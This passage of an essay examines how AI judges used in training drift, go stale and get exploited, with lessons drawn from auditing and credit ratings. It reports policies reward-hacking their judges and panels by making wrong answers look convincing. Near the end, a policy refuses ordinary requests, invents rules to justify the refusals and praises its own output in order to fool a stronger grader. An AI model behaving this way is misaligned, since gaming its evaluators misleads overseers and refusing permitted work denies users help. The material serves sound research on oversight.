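Rules that force companies to change their financial auditors have a weaker record. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that incoming auditors there worked extra hours, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first years after a change than later. *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo et al., 2009) found no evidence that a Spanish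 rule made auditors more willing to warn that a client might fail.

These rules replace the whole audit firm, which means losing its files and its knowledge of the client. Rotating individual auditors within a firm preserves much more of both, but Short and colleagues note that most calls for rotation have concerned whole firms. California's greenhouse gas rules, for example, require companies to change their verification firm every six years.

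### Bank examiners who take turns

Inspections can also rotate between two agencies with different standards. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The law sets the schedule in advance, so a bank's condition doesn't determine who inspects it. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

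Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The average rating therefore moved in a saw-tooth pattern, worsening after federal inspections and recovering after state ones.

The local economy mattered most to the gap between state and federal examiners. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. It was narrower where the state spent more of its budget on training and where more of its examiners had over five years' experience, which again suggests that long service makes inspectors better at the job. Self-interest did not explain the gap. States with more convictions for official corruption were no more lenient, and states whose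 examiners more often moved on to jobs in finance were less lenient.

Self-interest may still play some part, because state examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which pay higher fees to the state agencies. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and either of these could also explain the leniency.

The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected to an early draft of the study. It pointed out that state and federal examiners coordinate their work and often agree on a rating together, that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, and that the draft had no evidence for its suggestion that banks had captured state supervisors. The 2013 version found no support for corruption, which in effect concedes the last point. Coordination should make the two agencies' ratings more alike, so it is unlikely to explain why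 they differ.

The objection about harshness is stronger, but Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the state ratings were too generous. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress later when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. They acknowledge that this does not prove leniency caused the distress.

Regularly changing examiners did not make supervision stricter in this case. When banks moved from being inspected by both agencies every time to being inspected by each in turn, their ratings improved relative to those of similar nationally chartered banks, and they reported fewer bad loans. The more lenient agency now did half of the inspections alone. But alternation also revealed a difference in the agencies' standards that would have been very hard to see if each had always inspected its own banks.

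### What familiarity means for a judge in training

The longer a policy trains against a frozen judge, the more of the judge's errors it can find. Updating the judge creates a different risk, because the policy's outputs can influence how the judge changes.

A developer can control this by choosing how many steps the policy takes between updates to the judge and how much each update may change it.

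### When repeated retraining settles down

A branch of machine-learning theory called performative prediction studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out its basic results in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once people or systems have reacted to the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on an example z. Here the model is the judge, and D(θ) contains the outputs of a policy trained against it. One round of retraining chooses

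θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_now).

A judge is stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same judge. Whether retraining reaches a stable judge depends on three quantities:

- ε, how far the data shift when the judge changes by one unit
- β, how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error
- γ, how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum

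Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable judge by at most ρ = εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the distance falls to less than a thousandth of its original size within ten rounds.

Suppose a judge learns just one thing, a preferred length for answers. People's own taste would set it at 100 words, but the policy's adaptation to the judge adds ε times the current preference, so that

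next preference = 100 + ε × current preference.

In this example ρ equals ε. With ε = 0.5, a judge's preferred answer length starts at 100 words, rises to 150, 175 and 187.5, and settles at 200, twice what people wanted. With ε = 1.2, it rises to 220, 364 and 537 and keeps growing.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any one of the assumptions fails, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with a best model but no stable one. Wolf and colleagues point out that the assumption about ε generally fails for reward models, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy.

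Suppose a policy chooses between two equally common answers, and an update moves the judge's score for answer A from 0.01 below B's to 0.01 above it. A policy that only maximises its score switches from always giving B to always giving A. A KL penalty of strength b makes this shift smaller, because the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/b) and rescales. With b = 0.1, the share of A rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. Keeping the policy near its starting point therefore also makes the judge's retraining more likely to converge.

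### Stable judges can still be bad ones

In the theory, the best model is the one with the lowest error on the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model is close to the best one when the data respond only weakly to the model. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the error can change with the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that stability is easier to confirm and that the main methods for reaching it need only retraining.

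*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that retraining can converge on the worst model available when the data respond more strongly. In a simple case, the model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, its error on a data point z is −zθ + θ²/2, and the average value of z is εθ. Retraining replaces θ with εθ, so for any ε below 1, θ shrinks toward the only stable point, θ = 0. The average error of a model on its own data is (½ − ε)θ². With ε = 0.75, this error is −0.25 at either end of the range and 0 at the stable point, the highest possible, so each round of retraining makes the model worse. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it only puts the stable and best models within 1.5 of each other, and here they are 1 apart.

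A further problem for judges is that the theory measures error against whatever labels the loop supplies. A judge that accepts every output and retrains on its own verdicts, for example, would predict those verdicts perfectly and never change. It would be stable and have no error by the theory's measure, even though its false-positive rate would be 100%.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It shows that when a model's influence on the data is linear, retraining can pick out the factors that the model does not influence, even when they are weak compared with the model's own influence. In the answer-length example, that factor is the 100 words that come from people's own taste. If a judge retrains only on its own verdicts, its data contains no such factor.

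### An experiment with 4,096 possible outputs

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) tested the effect of update speed in a setting small enough to measure without sampling error. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that the judge never observes directly. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts with a partly correct estimate of quality.

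In the basic version, Sarr updated the judge after every policy update. The policy's true quality rose in the first round of training and then barely changed, although the judge's scores for the policy's outputs kept rising. By the third round the policy was producing almost the same output every time, so the judge was learning from a tiny part of the range of possible outputs.

| How Sarr updated the judge | Final true quality | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
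|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| After every 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| After every 10, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Reset at intervals to near its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Constant correction toward true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The true labels in the fourth row came from a small random sample of all outputs. Sarr treats the last row as an upper limit because no real developer has unlimited access to the truth.

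Freezing the judge kept it much more accurate than constantly updating it did, but hardly improved the policy. Slower updates gave a better policy than either, which suggests the best update speed lies between the two. Resets helped less and made training less steady, because some runs found better outputs after a reset and others lost their earlier gains.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Sarr ran the basic version five times, and one run that ended badly lowered its average. For each remedy, Sarr reported the best of several settings. Slower updates alone had three schedules and slower updates with true labels had six combinations, so the small gain from 1.91 to 1.98 might come from having more settings to choose from. The experiment also used no language or prompts and tested only one size of output space. A policy with 4,096 options comes to favour one almost at once,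 while a language model may keep exploring for much longer.

Some evidence from larger models points the same way. Chen and Pan's image judge lost less accuracy when its weights followed the policy's weights only gradually. But Hong and colleagues used labels from outside the loop and updated their mathematics judge at every step without this loss.

How often to update the judge therefore depends on where the labels come from. If each update on the judge's own verdicts adds some leniency, updating a tenth as often adds about a tenth as much leniency over the same training run. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and it gives the policy ten times as long to exploit each version of the judge. With correct outside labels, frequent updates mostly remove errors, and the main reason to update less often is the cost of the labels.

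### How quickly a judge goes out of date

How long a developer can safely wait before updating a judge depends partly on how fast judges age. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with two generations of language models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. The team trained nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, to tell the right answer from the wrong one when the same model had written both.

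All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers than on the older models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers instead were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers. They remained usable on the older answers, where the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

A developer doesn't have to train a new judge from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues also continued training judges on new answers after they had been trained on old ones. For two of the three base models, these judges came within a point of those trained from scratch on new answers, and for the third they fell 3.3 points short.

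Judges often scored lower on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points. A developer who collects the policy's latest answers to the same prompts could therefore miss much of the decline.

None of these models had trained against the judges, so the study measures how judges go stale when no model is exploiting them. A loss of a few points between generations is mild compared with Chen and Pan's result, in which a frozen image judge lost most of its agreement with the outside panel during a single run of training against it. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a judge becomes less reliable mainly through use as a training target. The retraining in Singh and colleagues' study also used correct labels, so its gains are weak evidence about a judge that retrains on its own verdicts.

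### The case for leaving the judge alone

Updating a judge costs money and can introduce new errors, so it needs a reason. In two experiments from 2026, policies improved a good deal with a judge that never changed.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted a judge of about 27 billion parameters once, using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then froze it. A policy of 1.7 billion parameters trained against this judge for 100 steps. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. On average, the judge never overrated this policy's answers.

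The judge did less well when the team trained a policy for 50 steps only on problems that the policy usually failed. On average, the judge gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH500, compared with 3.1 points when trained with the answer key. The share of wrong answers that the judge called correct stayed at 9% to 10%, so it was overconfident from the start and did not get worse as the policy trained.

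*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* covers a wider range of tasks. It used 12 off-the-shelf judges, unchanged, to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Policies trained against the inexpensive model Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.01 lower, on a scale with a maximum of 1, than those trained against the best judge in each comparison. Grading with it cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the frontier models used for the final evaluation.

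The same experiments suggest that a judge's test results may not predict how well it works in training. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and the smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well (F1 of about 0.76 for each). The policy trained against Gemma was among the best, but the one trained against Qwen3 8B scored lower than it had before training. That policy had also started from Qwen3 8B, so its judge was its own original version. The team did not test for reward hacking, so the cause is unclear.

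Both experiments were short. The mathematics experiment was a single run of 100 steps, in which the policy produced 25,600 answers and the judge was about 15 times the policy's size. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* were nominally 101 steps long, or roughly 97,000 answers. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' frozen judge failed at around step 120, and Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policy was well past its peak by step 460. Steps differ in size between experiments, so 100 steps is not a safe limit for other systems. The results show that a good frozen judge can last through a short run, but not how long it would last in a longer one.

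### Updating on evidence instead of on a schedule

A developer can decide when to update the judge by regularly labelling some of the policy's latest outputs. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate starts at 10%. In a sample of 100 wrong outputs, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a rise to 20%, but detecting a rise to 13% at two standard errors would take about 400 wrong outputs. The sample has to include outputs that the judge accepted, since the harmful errors are among them.

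The update can also be much smaller than a full retraining. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* has two numbers that convert its raw estimate into a probability, and a developer can refit them while leaving everything else fixed. On programming answers, where the judge was badly overconfident, refitting them with 100 labelled examples cut its average calibration error from 14.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Because only two numbers change, the policy's outputs can have little effect on the judge. But refitting raises or lowers scores without changing their order, so if the judge ranks an exploit above a good answer, the developer must retrain the judge itself to correct it.

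## Whether several judges are better than one

Adding judges helps only if the new ones make different mistakes from the old ones. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong answers, and a developer counts an answer as correct only if all three accept it. If the judges err independently, 2.7% of wrong answers get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all accept the same wrong answers, 30% get through, the same as with one judge.

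Economists have also argued for extra supervisors, but mainly as a way to stop one supervisor from siding with the firm.

### Auditors who check each other

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company whose shareholders rely on auditors for information about a manager. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive but never colludes. Under the best contract, shareholders may call in the external auditor at random, which resembles labelling a random sample of a policy's outputs. A drawback of harsher punishment is that the manager will offer the internal auditor a larger bribe to avoid it.

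An auditor who never colludes may not exist. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, therefore assumed that every auditor can be bought, and set two of them against each other. Suppose an honest report would cost the manager 100, so the manager can offer each auditor at most 50 to lie. The owner promises 60 to an auditor who exposes the other's lie, and imposes a penalty worth 60 on the liar. One auditor's payoffs are then:

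| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth pays more in both columns, so both auditors tell the truth and the owner never has to pay the reward. With a single auditor, the owner would have to pay 100 to match the largest possible bribe.

Sending a second auditor only some of the time costs less than always sending two, but Kofman and Lawarree found that it deters collusion only if the owner sometimes tells the second auditor that another has already been there, and keeps the manager uncertain. An auditor who knows that a colleague has lied can earn a reward by exposing the lie, so will demand a larger bribe than the manager can afford after bribing the first auditor.

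The scheme fails if the auditors can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. It also assumes that both auditors always learn the truth, so any disagreement means that one of them is lying. If two language-model judges make the same mistake without colluding, their verdicts agree and the scheme doesn't detect the error.

### Watchdogs with something to lose

In their companion paper, Laffont and Tirole considered whether consumers could keep a regulatory agency honest. The agency may help a firm by overstating the firm's costs. Consumers can pay to investigate and take any proof to court, but their incentive to do so depends on how the agency sets prices. If the price has to cover all of the firm's costs, an overstatement raises consumers' bills and gives them a reason to investigate. If taxpayers cover the fixed costs, the overstatement leaves the price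 unchanged, so consumers never investigate and the agency always colludes with the firm.

Consumers with a stake in the outcome don't eliminate collusion. If exposing it would save them 100 and an investigation costs 5, they will investigate only when they think the chance of collusion is at least 5%. Cheaper investigation therefore makes collusion rarer.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation, with access to the regulator's information. They saw that the conditions that help an agency and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the agency, and that remedies such as rotating staff discourage both. A well-informed outside group might prevent harmful capture without ending cooperation. The group doesn't have to attend every meeting. An Australian consumer federation sat on only about 50 product-standards committees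 at a time, but it sometimes asked for other committees' draft standards and minutes so that it could step in later.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A watchdog's aims can also differ from the public's.

A language-model judge has no stake in finding mistakes unless a developer gives it one, as Wu and colleagues did with their critic.

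### More raters, worse ratings

Adding supervisors can make the existing ones less reliable if they all compete to please the firms they assess. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated American corporate bond ratings, and the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. A third agency, Fitch, supplied fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how competition affected ratings.

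Where Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the market's view of the bonds less closely. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

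Fitch did not enter industries at random, so some other change could have caused both its growth and the decline in rating quality. Becker and Milbourn found evidence that Fitch's growth was not related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. They also found that where Fitch had grown, accounting figures predicted default as well as before, so default had not become harder to foresee. They think the most likely explanation is that competition weakened agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. A strict agency gives up some revenue now to protect its future business, and that future business is worth less when there is more competition.

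Competition has had the opposite effect elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market, and another that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Those analysts get their pay indirectly from investors, not from the companies they analyze, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may take ten years or more to test.

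A developer who tries several judges for training and keeps the one that gives the most flattering scores favors lenient judges, much as competition for customers would. Even without that selection, a panel of judges may provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### How many votes a panel is worth

If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

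independent votes. With ρ = 0, every judge counts in full. With ρ = 1, the whole panel counts as one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

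The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and on 9.1% of these they were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On two other sets of sentences, and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. (A developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best.)

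Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including giving more weight to judges known to be more accurate. The methods that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

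Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asking them to pick the better of two answers. The table covers 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

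| Panel | Average accuracy of its members | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models seldom erred, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still gave the best verdicts. The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a panel contains, but a few good judges with similar errors can outperform many poor ones with different errors. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against their 68.0%.

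Training the same model twice to get a second judge adds very little. Hossain and colleagues found that judges that differed only in their random training seed had more closely correlated errors than different models did, and that adding the second copy was worth 0.11 of a vote. They also warn that if a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, the majority can become less reliable even while the average correlation falls. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to look for such groups.

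Both studies used fixed collections of examples, which are an easier test for a panel than a policy in training.

### Wrong answers that fool other judges too

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy, the small language model Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts and then showed its answers to judges from other model families. The training resembled the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues. Each training round used 128 grade-school mathematics questions, with no correct answers for the judge to consult.

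Zhou measured the effect with a hidden anchor. A program checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the known solutions. The judge never saw those solutions, and the results were not used in training, so neither the policy nor the judge could adapt to the check.

Self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while the policy's accuracy stayed near 0.20, so the gap between them reached 74 points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

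Zhou also froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. Because the judge had not changed, the increase came from exploitation, not leniency drift. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and neater, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

The other judges had played no part in the training, but they too accepted more of the policy's wrong answers afterwards:

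| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the unanimous panel's rate rose from 44% to 65%. In the run shown, the panel ended up accepting 55% of wrong answers and only about 64% of right ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct.

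If the three judges had erred independently, a panel requiring unanimity would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76, the product of their separate false-positive rates) and 47% afterwards. Before training, shared errors nearly doubled the panel's false-positive rate. After training, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have been unreliable even if their errors had been independent.

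When the panel supplied the reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy's accuracy did not change.

The 74-point gap depended on Zhou making the policy answer in a short fixed format without working through the problem. This deliberate handicap kept the policy's accuracy low and left many wrong answers that could be made to look right. When the policy could reason, it got 76% to 88% of questions right before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation.

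The problem also appeared in programming without the handicap. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem and then chose the one it judged best. Choosing this way instead of at random widened the gap from 20 points to 59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed the real tests only from 27% to 29%.

### Why counting the votes differently does not help

Zhou proved that no ordinary voting rule can solve the problem if all the judges respond to the same thing, namely how plausible an answer looks. The argument goes like this:

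1. The more plausible a wrong answer looks, the more likely each judge is to accept it.
2. Under majority voting, unanimity or any similar rule, an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.
3. The panel is therefore also more likely to accept a wrong answer that looks more plausible.
4. Training makes the policy's wrong answers look more plausible, so the panel accepts more of them, whichever rule the developer chose.

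Suppose each of three judges accepts a clumsy wrong answer 10% of the time and a convincing one 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity lets through 0.1% of the clumsy answers and 73% of the convincing ones. If the policy starts by producing equal numbers of each, the panel accepts about 36% of its wrong answers. Once training has made all the wrong answers convincing, the panel accepts 73% of them, and a majority vote would accept 97%.

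The proof does not apply to a judge that uses different evidence. A judge that runs a program can reject it for failing a test, however plausible the code looks. If approval must be unanimous, one such judge can block a wrong answer even when two easily fooled judges would outvote it under majority voting. But unanimity also lets a single judge that is too strict block right answers.

### Making the judge answer first

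Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the model was the same and the policy's answer was visible both times. A Llama judge under the same rule accepted 3.5%.

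A short argument shows why this works. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong and the judge accepts it. The judge must then have written the same answer, so the judge was wrong too. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy.

The judge in this experiment solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because a judge and a policy that are both wrong often give different wrong answers. The judge had earlier accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, more than its 7% error rate would allow if it had worked independently, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced it.

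Zhou also used this kind of judging as the reward, this time hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, so the method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

The judge had a large advantage in the experiment because it could work through the problems, while the policy had to answer without reasoning and got only about 20% right. A developer whose judge can solve 93% of the problems could use the judge's answers almost as an answer key.

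The bound gives less protection when the judge and the policy make the same mistakes. The judge's accuracy in the formula must be measured on the questions the policy gets wrong, which may also be the hardest for the judge. If a policy has learned to give exactly the judge's answers, and both are right 93% of the time, the judge accepts all of the policy's errors. Its false-positive rate is then 100%, which the bound allows because the judge's accuracy on those questions is zero. The judge–truth gap would still be only 7 points, but the policy could not improve by training against this judge.

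Answering first can also widen the gap if the judge is too weak. On the programming problems, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but reduced it from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters.

The method also requires answers that a program can check for a match. Two good essays on the same subject will differ in almost every sentence, so a judge that writes its own essay first still has to decide whether the policy's essay is good. That decision depends on how the policy's essay looks, so the bound no longer applies. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit in advance to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but has not tried this.

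### High scores from a stronger judge

On open-ended tasks, developers often check a policy by having a stronger model that wasn't used in training evaluate its responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a policy can learn to fool that model too. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

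Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of near-perfect scores from their own judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. If the team had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. All of them refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with made-up rules, and added text praising the response itself. The high scores therefore did not reflect quality. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to include a warning about this trick, but the model still did not detect it.

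This policy also fooled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models scored lower on the benchmark.

The small judges may have picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only on gpt-oss-120b's scores, and not its reasoning, each policy fooled the judge it was trained with but not gpt-oss-120b. If this explanation is right, training a judge to imitate the model that will later check the policy makes that check less independent.

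This result makes a rising score from a larger model weak evidence of improvement until someone has read the outputs. It does not undermine the evidence of exploitation from Gao, Wolf, Raychev and their colleagues, which rests on falling scores from such a model.
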